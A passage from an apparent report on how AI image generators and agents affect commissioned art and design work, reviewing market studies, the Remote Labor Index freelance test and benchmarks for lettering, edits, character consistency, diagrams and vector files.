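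| Outcome | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures | +119% | +136% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| New pictures made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Artists working without AI | −22% | −29% |
| Total sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of pictures made without AI | −32% | −28% |

The 2025 column converts the regression's logarithms into percentages. The best-known figures, 78% more images and 39% more sales, are unconverted logarithms, so they understate the growth. Waikar (2025) repeats the unconverted figures in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, written for Stanford, where Goldberg teaches.

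The loss of sales for pictures made without AI is a firmer result than the growth in total sales. The platform shows whether a picture has ever sold but not when, so Goldberg and Lam assumed that every sale happened in the month the picture was published. When they instead spread the sales over later months, the estimated growth in total sales fell from 48% to 13%, while the loss for pictures made without AI stayed at about a third.

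Dividing sales by the number of artists gives a rough idea of how those who kept working without AI fared. On average, each sold about 12% less in the 2025 version and about as much as before in the 2026 version. Goldberg and Lam believe mainly weaker artists left, since the pictures by those who remained looked more likely to sell. If so, average sales per artist should have risen, so a flat average suggests that many of those who stayed lost sales too.

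"Left" also has a narrow meaning here, because the study counts artists per search term and month. A photographer who switched from pictures of tennis balls to pictures of cars would count as leaving one market and entering another. Anyone who switched to pictures of brands would enlarge the comparison group and make the losses elsewhere look larger than they were. Goldberg and Lam got largely similar results when they gave more weight to brand markets whose pictures looked least like those in the AI markets.

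Much of the decline came before AI pictures could compete on the site. The platform announced the policy about six months before putting it into effect, and in that time the number of new pictures made without AI fell by about 14%, compared with 20% later. Artists may have left in protest or expected worse to come. Some buyers may also have been trying AI tools elsewhere, but that would explain the fall only if buyers replaced ordinary pictures more often than pictures of brands.

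### Variety, small subjects and pictures of people

More pictures don't necessarily give buyers more choice. Goldberg and Lam measured variety by using a computer model to turn each picture into a list of about a thousand numbers, with similar pictures getting similar lists. They then calculated how far new pictures were from the average picture in the same market before AI. In the 2025 version of their paper, AI pictures were often unlike earlier ones and increased variety overall, though variety among pictures made without AI declined slightly.

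The 2026 version is less favourable. AI pictures cluster heavily around similar content, which may limit their value to buyers. A buyer looking for a smiling businessman, for example, may find hundreds of nearly identical new pictures. Artists working without AI have moved into niches, where a photographer earns more because few others cover the same subject.

Goldberg and Lam conclude that small markets are particularly at risk, but by their own estimates, artists working without AI lost more in larger markets. Sales of pictures made without AI fell by 23% in markets with fewer than about 374 pictures before AI and by 38% in larger ones. AI took a larger role in the small markets, where total sales rose by 63%, compared with 35% in the larger ones.

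Legal requirements seem to have given pictures of people some protection from AI. The platform requires a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears, and a seller may struggle to provide one for a generated face. In markets where most pictures show people, output made without AI fell by 17%, compared with 23% elsewhere. Sales of pictures made without AI still fell by about a third in both.

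AI pictures also sell less often than others, at least on Adobe Stock. Stock Performer, which tracks sales for people who sell stock pictures, found that 9% of AI pictures uploaded since 2022 had sold at least once, compared with 13% of all pictures. The lower rate matters little to a seller who can produce hundreds of pictures in an afternoon, but those pictures still appear alongside everyone else's in the search results.

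### Who loses, and what applies to commissions

The studies seem to disagree about which artists are hurt most. In the logo contests, designers who had done only simple work were the most likely to leave, and on the stock site the weaker artists seem to have left. On Pixiv, the most prolific illustrators cut back most, and Hui and colleagues found that Upwork's best freelancers were not protected. But a person who posts more than twelve illustrations a month probably makes many quick, single pictures, and a freelancer can earn hundreds of good reviews from small logos. The kind of work an artist sells may therefore predict losses better than the artist's skill.

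Total output grew on Pixiv and the stock site, and contest entries multiplied on Freelancer.com, but payment and attention grew less or not at all. Each contest still has a limited prize, bookmarks per illustration fell on Pixiv, and stock sales rose by a smaller percentage than the number of pictures for sale. Cheaper pictures increased demand on the stock site, but the extra sales went to people using AI.

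The stock results apply most directly to the simplest commissions, such as a picture for a blog post. Before AI, a client might have commissioned an illustration because no stock picture showed the right subject. Sales grew fastest in the small, specialized markets where such gaps were most likely, so some of these clients may now find a suitable picture for a few dollars. The study can't confirm this because it has no data on what the buyers would have done otherwise. It also leaves out people who stopped buying stock pictures and started generating their own, so it may understate the loss to artists.

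The results are much weaker evidence about commissions that depend on revisions or finished files, because nobody revises a stock picture for a buyer and fan art has no client. Logo contests have a client and a brief, but the best evidence on how their designers reacted involves a tool that is now obsolete.

Pixiv offers a test of the prediction that sets of matching pictures would move to AI later than single ones. In late 2022, AI's share of new illustrations was more than five times its share of comics, and illustrators fared worse than comic artists, as predicted. But a comic artist telling their own story differs from an author who commissions thirty pictures of the same child, because the author can switch to a generator as soon as it keeps the child's face consistent. By 2026, image generators were much better at this, so comic artists would no longer make a good comparison group.

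## AI agents given whole freelance projects

Sales and uploads show which artists lost work, but not whether AI could have done the jobs that disappeared. Researchers can test this by giving an AI agent the brief for a project that a freelancer has already finished. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps and operates other software.

### The Remote Labor Index

The largest test of this kind is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI launched in October 2025. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) recruited 358 experienced Upwork freelancers and paid them an average of $41 per project for samples of past work. Clients had originally paid for most of the 240 projects in the final set.

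Each project consists of a brief, the files the freelancer needed and the freelancer's finished work. One brief is for two Halloween-themed Facebook adverts that use the client's recipe pictures and include a slogan, a 20% discount and a coupon code. The freelancers also reported their hours and price. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

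The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including illustration, logo design, graphic design, game art, game development, 3D modelling and animation. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that depends on talking to the client or working in a team. They also left out content writing and related categories, partly because AI could already do many of those jobs, so the result probably understates how much freelance work AI can do overall, though this matters less for design.

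For each project, three human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. They were taught about common AI faults, such as a pixel image where the brief asks for vector graphics, and told to excuse small flaws if the professional's version had similar ones. The automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

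The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost all the AI work failed, and two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The audits are better evidence that the judging was reliable. The researchers rechecked every project the judges had passed, and two of them re-examined 50 random comparisons and found no good AI work that the judges had rejected. Outsiders can't repeat the test, because 230 of the projects are private to keep them out of AI training data. Epoch AI, a research institute that grades AI tests, marks this one "Not enough info" on its *Remote Labor Index* page.

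### From 6 projects to 38

The best agent at launch, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard shows how much the rate had risen by July 2026. The last column is the rate multiplied by 240.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.0 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
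| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a score of 16.1% for Fable 5 in early July. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that judges had scored only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. The 16.1% is consistent with Fable 5 completing 35 of those 218 projects, and completing 3 of the other 22 would make its score 15.8% for all 240.

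Some of the improvement comes from giving the agents more resources. In 2025, they spent an average of $2.34 per project and never more than $30. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the three models tested in mid-2026 had up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second AI agent also reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client might, and the first agent revised it. The published figures don't separate the effect of these changes from that of better models. A client could use both, so the split matters little for commissions.

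Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so 15.8% is probably below what the best agents can do now.

### Rings, adverts and bathrooms

The Index has no published automation rates by type of work, so the evidence on design consists of examples and a summary of failures. Most of the successes in 2025 were creative projects, especially audio and pictures, and they included logos and adverts. Manus completed the Halloween adverts. These are single, flat pictures whose lettering and content a client can check at a glance, the kind of commission that, according to the theory, clients will move to AI first.

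In about 400 evaluations, judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the work, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%, such as a house that looked different from one 3D view to the next. A piece of work could have several faults. Some videos were far too short, such as one that ran eight seconds when the brief asked for eight minutes. Some browser games worked, but their graphics weren't good enough. A game also has to meet many requirements at once. One brief asks for falling objects that bounce and merge, controls for phones and computers, music, sound effects and a total size under 5 MB.

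By 2026, the best agents did better on such projects but still failed many of them. One client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut, a long oval with pointed ends, along with renders (realistic images made from the 3D model) in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier AI models, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded, a flaw that a customer looking at the render might miss but a professional would notice.

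Another project was a 60-second animated advert for a firm called Skyline Tree Services, drawn in a flat style and timed to a voiceover the client supplied. In 2025, judges rejected Gemini 2.5 Pro's version of what seems to be the same project. The newer models' animations were smoother and matched the voice better, but the Center for AI Safety says a client would not accept Fable 5's version as finished work.

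In the third example, an attractive picture hid a bad 3D model. The client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean plan, furniture layouts and renders of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made its picture of the bathroom with an image generator, and the 3D model it supplied was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client could have used the picture to show the idea to a spouse, but would have had to start again to view the room from another angle or give the model to a builder.

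### Longer projects were not harder

The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects in the Remote Labor Index by how long they took a professional and found that AI success stayed flat or rose slightly as the hours increased. Researchers often describe an AI model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in the time a skilled person would need, but that measure doesn't work on this index.

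The time a task takes a person doesn't reliably predict whether AI can do it. A detailed digital painting can take an illustrator days and an image generator seconds. Transcribing a piece of music or testing a game by playing it is quick for a skilled person, but current agents can't do either reliably. Long hours therefore don't protect an illustrator's commission from displacement, and a small technical job, such as cleaning up the moving parts of a game character, may be safer.

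The evidence that completion rates stay flat as projects get longer is thin. Only 84% of the projects have a recorded time, and even the best model completed 38 projects in all, so each length group contains only a few successes. A moderate decline in completion rates could easily go unnoticed.

Agents don't seem to be much better at small projects than at large ones. If this finding holds, agents' skill at small projects may not explain why, according to Upwork, AI has reduced activity on contracts of $500 or less. Small jobs may be disappearing first because they are quicker to check and a mistake costs less, or because small clients are more willing to accept imperfect work.

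### Judging by appearance

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to open both versions of a project and decide whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted this automated judge until it passed about the same share of projects by four earlier agents as human judges had, which was 3.3%. They then used it to judge two newer models.

| Model | Passed by human judges | Passed by the automated judge |
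|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but passed two to three times too many projects. It passed 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects, while human judges passed 15. According to the Center for AI Safety, checking the work properly requires opening the files in the right professional software and using it competently, which agents are worst at. To catch the fake bathroom render, for example, a judge had to open the 3D model.

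Many clients have the same problem. A jeweller's customer probably doesn't own 3D software, and a café owner may not know how to tell whether a logo file contains clean vector shapes or just an embedded pixel image. If clients checked no better than the automated judge, they would accept AI work two to three times as often as the automation rate implies, and discover many of the flaws later. A client can check a blog picture just by looking at it, because it has no hidden file.

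People who compare designs directly also rate AI far more highly. Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026) uses blind votes between pairs of designs made to real client briefs from the freelance marketplace Contra. Human designs won 74% of their comparisons and Claude Fable 5.2 won 73%, while an unreleased system called Gestalt won 90%. Human designs were rated 26 Elo points above Fable 5.2, which means Fable 5.2 would be expected to win about 46 of every 100 votes against them.

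On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 matched or beat the professional in 16 out of 100 projects. The newer model and the different briefs may explain some of this difference. But voters only choose the design they prefer, while the Index's judges reject good-looking work that the client couldn't use. The Contra result suggests that appearance is no longer the agents' main weakness in much graphic design.

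### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has run a similar test on the work of its own staff, which includes graphic design. The test grew out of a February 2026 trial in which the researcher Anson Ho gave agents three tasks based mostly on Ho's own job. The agents failed all three.

In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much information as a new employee would, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected all of this work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

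In one design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style but produced a graphic with too much information, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple chart. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. The coffee roaster also paid partly for decisions about what to leave out.

However, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. The institute now partly automates that step in its daily work. So AI has already taken over some of the simplest design work at Epoch, and the 65% figure excludes that work.

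Epoch repeated the exercise in November with Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard for employees. Both rounds used a small number of tasks from one organization, whose designers mostly make charts for readers of research, so the results are weak evidence about logos or character art.

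A score of 65% is compatible with an automation rate of 15.8% because a client who asks for ten things wants all ten. If an agent meets each of ten requirements 83% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole project right about 16% of the time. At 93% per requirement, it gets nearly half its projects right. As with the twelve fox poses, modest improvements in each part could raise the automation rate quickly.

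### From test results to lost commissions

The automation rate is a poor predictor of how many commissions will disappear. In 2022 and 2023, no AI system could take a brief and deliver a finished project, yet Demirci and colleagues found a 17% relative fall in posts for image creation. Even if the true figure was much lower, some clients commissioned less work before AI could match a professional from start to finish.

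The 84% of projects that Fable 5 failed include many where AI could replace part of the work, partly because the agents had to work alone. In 2025 they were instructed to ask no questions and deliver the finished files. A client using the same tool can look at a ring model, say that the prongs are too round and try again. A freelancer can also correct the model directly. If a jewellery designer who charges $300 for a ring model could correct Fable 5's version for $80, the Index would still count the project as a failure, even though the designer would earn $220 less.

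Clients may also accept less than professional quality. The judges ask whether the AI's work is as good as the professional's, but a client may prefer a free poster to a better one that costs $200. The designers Adobe interviewed had noticed this tolerance growing. Clients are more likely to accept lower quality in a social media picture than in a ring that someone has to manufacture.

Other features of the test make AI look better than it would in a real commission. Mazeika and colleagues made sure every brief contained all the information needed to finish the job, and the freelancer had settled the details with the client beforehand. The agent never had to find out that the roaster's bags take only one colour, or deal with a client who changed their mind after seeing the first version. Commissions that depend on this kind of conversation are likely to stay with designers longer than the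 results suggest. This matters less when clients use AI themselves, because they know what they want or find out as they go.

Cost also limits how often clients will hand over a whole project. A 15.8% chance of saving the median fee of $200 makes an attempt worth at most about $32. Judges in the 2025 test took an average of 11.4 minutes to check a project, which costs nearly $8 at $40 an hour. That leaves about $24 to spend on the agent. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, though most projects cost less. Trying the agent on every project might therefore lose money, but clients who know that agents do well on adverts and badly on jewellery can use them for adverts and hire designers for jewellery.

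## Tests of precision: lettering, edits, characters, diagrams and usable files

An AI agent can fail a whole project because of one small fault, such as a wrong coupon code on an otherwise good advert. Researchers use narrower benchmarks, each a scored set of tasks that tests one skill, to find out which parts of a commission AI does well. Clients who commission pictures depend mainly on five skills: exact lettering, edits that leave the rest of the picture alone, characters that look the same each time, correct diagrams, and files that other software can use.

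Most of these benchmarks use an AI judge, usually a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text. These judges often miss faults that a client would notice, so a flawed picture can still get a high score.

### Lettering and layout

A logo with a misspelt name is useless, and a poster with the wrong date may be worse than no poster. Image generators make many small errors that do no harm in a landscape, where a slightly misshapen leaf still looks like a leaf, but in lettering one wrong digit changes a phone number.

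*UltraText Bench* (2026) tests pictures that contain a lot of text. Its 432 instructions, half in English and half in Chinese, cover 24 kinds of scene, including posters, packaging, menus and infographics. Each instruction gives the exact wording of four to twelve pieces of text and describes where they belong. One example is a bakery front with a name on a wooden sign, a tagline, a chalkboard menu and opening hours on a brass plate, 423 characters in all. An AI judge compares each picture with the full list of required text. Correct and complete text makes up 60% of the score, legibility 30%, and placement and fit with the scene 10%.

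OpenAI's models improved greatly in a year. The English columns show the average score at three difficulty levels, with the average number of characters per picture.

| Model | Release | English, 490 characters | English, 1,023 characters | English, 2,387 characters | Overall, English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 | April 2025 | 75.8 | 61.4 | 37.9 | 37.9 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | December 2025 | 97.3 | 92.3 | 77.2 | 58.0 |
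| GPT Image 2 | April 2026 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 |

The two older models have low overall scores mainly because they wrote Chinese badly. GPT Image 1.5 was already good enough for most English posters with a few hundred characters. GPT Image 2 got its scores at the low quality setting.

These scores are ratings, though, and a 99 doesn't mean that 99% of the characters are right. The judge gave GPT Image 2 full marks on every measure for 1,440 of 1,723 pictures, including one of computer code with damaged small characters. Ten people helped check the judge, but the researchers don't report how often those people agreed with it. Even a tiny error rate matters on a poster with a lot of text. If a generator gets 999 of every 1,000 characters right, a 500-character poster will have no errors about 61% of the time. At 9,999 of every 10,000, the figure is 95%.

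An older test, CVTG-2K, uses text-recognition software and gives lower scores. It asks for several short texts in one picture. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) reports that GPT Image 2 got 90% of words right and GPT Image 1 got 86%. Some of GPT Image 2's 10% error probably comes from the software misreading decorative lettering. AI judges tend to overstate accuracy, since they can read a misspelt word as correct. The true accuracy is probably between the software's score and the AI judges' score.

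Tests with short texts also miss large differences between models. HiDream-O1-Image, an open model, beat GPT Image 2 by 0.979 to 0.960 on the English part of LongText-Bench, whose texts average about 120 characters. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes that benchmark as close to saturation for strong models. On *UltraText Bench*, HiDream-O1-Image scored 45.6 overall, less than half of GPT Image 2's score. A client who chooses a tool by its scores on older benchmarks could therefore get one that handles a shop sign well but produces an unusable menu.

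*UltraText Bench* divides the picture into nine areas and checks whether each text is in the correct one, but it doesn't test for a particular typeface or for margins of exactly 5 mm. A new café can accept any attractive lettering, but a firm with a house typeface needs that typeface, and the letters in a generated pixel image only imitate it. A designer who sets the words in a layout program gets both the spelling and the typeface exactly right.

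### Changing one part and keeping the rest

A generator that edits by conversation redraws the picture from its last output in each round of revision. Small changes to parts the client has already approved can therefore build up, as they do in a photocopy of a photocopy.

Many early tests were too short to show this. According to *ACEdit* (2026), earlier benchmarks chained three to five edits. *MTEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 chains of eight edits. After each edit, an AI judge compared the new picture with the original and with all the instructions so far, and scored from 0 to 10 how well the model had kept everything it had not been asked to change. The judge also scored whether the model had followed the latest instruction. If either score fell below 6, the chain scored zero from then on, because later edits would build on a spoiled picture.

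| Model | Consistency after 1 edit | After 3 | After 5 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 9.79 | 9.35 | 8.73 | 7.51 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.58 | 8.85 | 8.38 | 6.80 |
| GPT Image 2 | 8.72 | 8.07 | 7.32 | 5.81 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext (open model, 2025) | 8.77 | 6.42 | 4.04 | 1.76 |

The averages fall because of both slow drift and failed chains, which score zero. A surviving chain scores at most 10, so the averages also give a minimum survival rate. Nano Banana Pro averaged 8.83 for following the eighth instruction, so at least 88% of its chains had survived the first seven edits, a success rate of at least 98% per edit. GPT Image 2 averaged 7.11, so at least 71% of its chains had survived, a success rate of at least 95% per edit. In the earlier example of the twelve fox poses, nine good edits in ten were enough to make AI far cheaper than an illustrator.

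The pass mark of 6 is looser than many clients' standards. A roaster who asked for a smaller mountain may reject a logo in which one letter has become slightly wider, while the judge would probably pass it. A client who sees only the latest version may also miss the drift, because the picture still looks good. Chen and colleagues measured general visual quality separately, and GPT Image 2's score barely changed over eight edits, from 4.22 to 4.17 out of 5. Some flaws were visible by the eighth edit, though, such as marks in a plain sky.

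User votes are a poor guide to how well a model keeps a picture stable through repeated edits. On Arena's voting leaderboard for edits that combine several pictures, GPT Image 2 is about 90 points ahead of Nano Banana Pro, which on the usual Elo scale means voters would prefer it about 63% of the time. Yet Nano Banana Pro kept pictures much more stable in the eight-edit chains. Voters compare two finished results and may not care that a background chair has moved.

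The newest tools came out after these tests. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) promises edits that keep characters, products and brand details consistent. But OpenAI's *image generation* guide warns that developers can make the model plan more before it draws, which helps with dense text and complex layouts but can introduce unwanted changes. Ideogram, a rival, released version 4.6 on 19 November 2026 and reports that it ranked first in a multi-step editing test by the data firm Rapidata, with 1,892 points. Its previous version scored 1,866, a difference within the margin of error, and ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 scored 1,805.

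Ideogram also lets users supply a mask, an outline of the area to change. A mask makes the problem much easier, because anyone with an image editor can paste the changed area over the approved picture and leave every other pixel the same. This works for a new hat or a different date, but not when the client asks for softer light across the whole scene.

### The same character in every picture

Researchers test whether a tool could handle jobs such as the thirty-page children's book or the twelve fox poses by giving it a reference picture and a description of a new scene, then comparing the result with the reference. *Scaling Multi-Reference Image Generation with Dynamic Reward Optimization* (2026) includes a guide for scoring this comparison out of 10. A score of 2 means that the picture shows the right kind of thing but not the same individual. At 8, differences are visible only on close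 inspection, and at 10 the subject looks as though it had been reused in a new setting.

Under the guide, the judge must ignore artistic style, lighting and pose. A book also needs a consistent style, so a picture could score 10 and still look out of place next to the others.

Research systems have made moderate progress. On DreamBench, a common test scored from 0 to 1, *FrameForge* (2026) reports that its system scored 0.739 for consistency with the reference, compared with 0.574 for BLIP-Diffusion, which builds on a 2022 version of Stable Diffusion. Commercial tools may do better. OpenAI said in September that its model had improved at preserving subjects from reference photos, and in November it promised consistent characters, but it gave no success rate in either announcement.

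Automated scores for consistency are unreliable. *A Threshold-Free Visual-Semantic Matching Metric for Evaluating Consistency in Subject-Driven Image Generation* (2026) describes a test in which people marked the inconsistent areas in 300 pairs of pictures from three generators. An AI judge gave nearly every pair between 75 and 95 out of 100, however many faults the pair contained. On a separate set of 80 pairs, the correlation between the faults and the score, which would be 1 for a perfect measure, was 0.108 for a judge based on Google's Gemini and 0.014 for CLIP, an older model that matches pictures with captions. The researchers' own measure did better but was still far from perfect, reaching 0.634 on that set and 0.438 on the 300 pairs.

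A system can also get a high score by copying. If the reference shows a fox sitting and the new picture shows the same fox sitting in front of a castle, the two foxes match closely, even though the developer wanted the fox to jump. *MorphSIG* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed to stop generators from keeping the original pose. It also introduces a benchmark with varied drawing styles, because the existing ones contain too little stylized art. Clients who commission characters mostly want stylized art, so the older benchmarks are a poor guide to how well generators would do their jobs.

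The two main ways to keep a character consistent are to use a tool that draws from reference pictures or to train a small add-on for the generator on many pictures of that character. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) found that reference-based tools usually produced good pictures but let the character drift, while add-ons gave a closer likeness, often with worse picture quality. *Beyond Facial Consistency* (2026) adds that most methods handle only one level of consistency, so the face may match while the clothing or body shape changes.

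Authors can reduce drift by making every page from the same reference sheet. If they make page 12 from page 11, the errors add up as they do in a chain of edits. Even with a shared sheet, the pages still differ, and the author has to compare thirty pictures to find the differences.

### Diagrams as pictures

Generators have improved much more slowly at diagrams than at lettering. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) scored nine image generators on natural-science illustrations, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT Image 2 did best at following the instructions, with 0.66 against 0.60 for GPT Image 1.5, but it was hardly better on the precision of the content, with 0.70 against 0.69. In the test of dense text, GPT Image 2 scored 99 out of 100 and GPT Image 1.5 scored 58.

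A diagram can look plausible and have every label spelled correctly but still show the wrong relationships. *SciDiagBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific diagrams, found that pictures scored higher for appearance and organization than for accuracy.

Faulty arrows are common in AI-generated diagrams. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) tested PaperBanana, a system in which AI agents plan a scientific figure and an image generator draws it. When GPT Image 2 did the drawing, the figures often contained arrows that were disconnected or led nowhere. Two AI judges disagreed completely about how much this mattered, so the question remains unsettled. Gemini 3.1 Pro overlooked the arrows and ranked the system first, with 56.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra treated them as serious errors and ranked it last, with 18.3.

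The researchers' own system first draws the figure in draw.io, a diagram program whose boxes and arrows a person can move. An image generator then works from both the written instructions and a picture of that diagram, so it can copy the links instead of working them out from a long description.

### Diagrams as code

A chatbot can also write code that draws the diagram, commonly in SVG, Mermaid or TikZ. SVG, the standard vector format on the web, lists shapes with their positions and colours. Mermaid lists boxes and links, and a program arranges them. TikZ places each element by coordinates and is popular for mathematical figures. *CAGE* (2026) recommends Mermaid or the similar language Graphviz for flowcharts, TikZ for mathematical illustrations, and SVG or a plotting library for the complex shapes in biology.

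*Text to Automata Diagrams* (Young, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared generating diagrams as pictures with generating them as code. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, described diagrams that computer science students had drawn by hand, and people corrected the descriptions. From both the original and corrected descriptions, the model produced a picture directly and also wrote TikZ code. Two people rated how well 20 of the results matched the students' drawings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

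| Description | Picture | TikZ code |
|---|---|---|
| As the AI wrote it | 2.85 | 2.95 |
| After human correction | 3.60 | 4.65 |

Code was much better when the description was right but hardly better when it was wrong. Similarly, a freelancer can't draw a correct process from a brief that leaves out a step. The sample is small, the model is old, and the TikZ ratings cover only the diagrams whose code ran, which was about 130 of roughly 190 after some automatic repairs.

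When a model draws a diagram by writing code, the typical failure is code that doesn't run. *TikZilla* (2026) found that GPT-5 frequently wrote TikZ that failed on complex scientific figures, while models trained for the task almost always wrote valid code. When code fails this way, the client sees an error message and can try again. Code that runs but draws the wrong thing, such as an angle in the wrong place (*Math-Vision Diagrams*, 2026), is more dangerous because no error message appears.

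Recent systems for scientific figures get most of their advantage from accuracy. *Figures as Programs* (2026) presents FigTree, which writes a figure as an editable program. FigTree beat PaperBanana by 23.6 points overall and Crafter, a stronger rival, by 9.6. Its lead over Crafter was about nine points each for faithfulness to the source and for conciseness, but only 1.4 for appearance. Image generators can do some of this work too. In the same study, GPT Image 2 on its own averaged 8.28 over eight measures, far above Nano Banana Pro's 5.04, though FigTree still came first.

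Checking and revision improve a figure however it is made. *Crafter* (2026) combined Nano Banana Pro with a team of AI agents, and all ten of the model's scores rose by 11 to 35 points.

### One flowchart drawn both ways

Suppose the coffee roaster wants a flowchart for new staff. The staff fill a bag and weigh it. If it holds less than 250 g, they top it up and weigh it again. Otherwise, they seal it. The flowchart needs five boxes, five arrows and two arrow labels, "Yes" and "No".

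The roaster could type that description into an image generator and get an attractive chart with bags and scales. Twelve details have to be right. If each is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chart is right 78% of the time. A chart with sixty such details would be right only 30% of the time. One arrow runs backwards from "Top up" to "Weigh bag". If it leads to "Seal bag" instead, staff will seal bags without checking the weight. The roaster can ask for a correction, but the generator then redraws the picture, so all twelve details need checking again.

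A chatbot could also write the chart in six lines of Mermaid:

```
flowchart TD
  A[Fill bag] --> B[Weigh bag]
  B --> C{Under 250 g?}
  C -->|Yes| D[Top up]
  D --> B
  C -->|No| E[Seal bag]
```

The first line sets the chart to run from top to bottom. Square brackets make a box, curly brackets make a diamond for a question, and the words between vertical bars label an arrow. A program then draws the chart, copying each label letter by letter and running every arrow from one shape to another, so no arrow can end in empty space.

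If the fifth line wrongly said `D --> E`, the roaster would change one letter, and comparing the two versions would show that no other line had changed. A computer can also check the chart from its code. *CAGE* lists three such checks: whether the code runs, whether it contains every required label, and whether the links meet the requirements. Here, a short script could confirm that the code contains the five links the roaster listed. *HistGramBench* (2026) applies the same idea to historical mathematical diagrams by checking labels and relations in the drawing the code produces.

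A picture is much harder for software to check. *FlowExtract* (2026) cites research in which vision-language models read the text in flowcharts reasonably well but scored below 0.30 on recovering the links, where 1 means finding every real link and adding no false ones. *SciFlow-Bench* (2026) tests image generators by converting their diagrams back into lists of boxes and links, but the conversion can introduce errors that weren't in the diagram.

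If the roaster sells 500 g bags but gave the wrong weight, neither method would catch the error. The Mermaid chart is also plain, and large charts can have crossing lines that someone has to untangle. A plain chart is good enough for a staff noticeboard. For an investor brochure, the roaster might pay a designer to make it attractive, or give it to an image generator and check the twelve details again.

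### Vector files and layers

A logo needs clean vector shapes. In a clean file, the mountain in the roaster's logo is one closed shape with a few points, so a designer can drag its peak or change its colour with a click. A messy file can look identical on screen but be almost impossible to edit.

Software that converts pictures to vectors often produces such files. *Render-in-the-Loop* (2026) examined two methods that adjust many shapes until together they resemble the target picture. Both pile strokes on top of each other, and the resulting files are bloated and hard to edit, animate or reuse. Language models that write SVG code directly tend to produce simpler shapes, closer to what a person would draw. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code that draws pictures, describes a conflict between detail and compactness, since copying every detail of a picture takes many shapes. The conflict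 is smallest for flat logos and greatest for painted character art.

Leading image generators have begun to offer vector files. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide*, developers can now request new images as SVG files, with optional transparent backgrounds. This threatens the $150 job of redrawing an AI logo for a small client. But the SVG format doesn't guarantee clean shapes. The client can check by opening the file in a drawing program and clicking on one part of the logo, such as a mountain. If the program selects the whole mountain, the shape is probably usable. If it selects only one of many fragments, a designer still has to clean up the file.

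Edits to vector files are easier to test than edits to pixel images, because a program can compare every shape before and after. *Vector-Bench* (2026) contains 40 drawings with about 85 elements each. A model has to make about five repairs per drawing and leave about 60 other objects unchanged. *VectorGym* (2026) uses human-checked examples to test whether models can write SVG code from descriptions, convert sketches and follow editing instructions.

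Many clients also want layers, so that they can change the text on a poster without touching the picture behind it. Unlike a flat image, an SVG file can keep the text and picture in separate groups. Ideogram, however, advertises a tool that produces editable text layers.

### 3D models that can move

*From Visual Synthesis to Interactive Worlds* (2026) lists what a game engine needs from a 3D model. The surface is a mesh of small polygons, which must have no holes and follow the form of the body, so that an elbow bends without collapsing. The model also needs a map that fits flat textures onto the surface, materials that respond to the game's lighting, a skeleton for animation, and a simple invisible outline that the engine uses to detect collisions. Few generated models have all of these, and people spend a lot of time adding them by hand.

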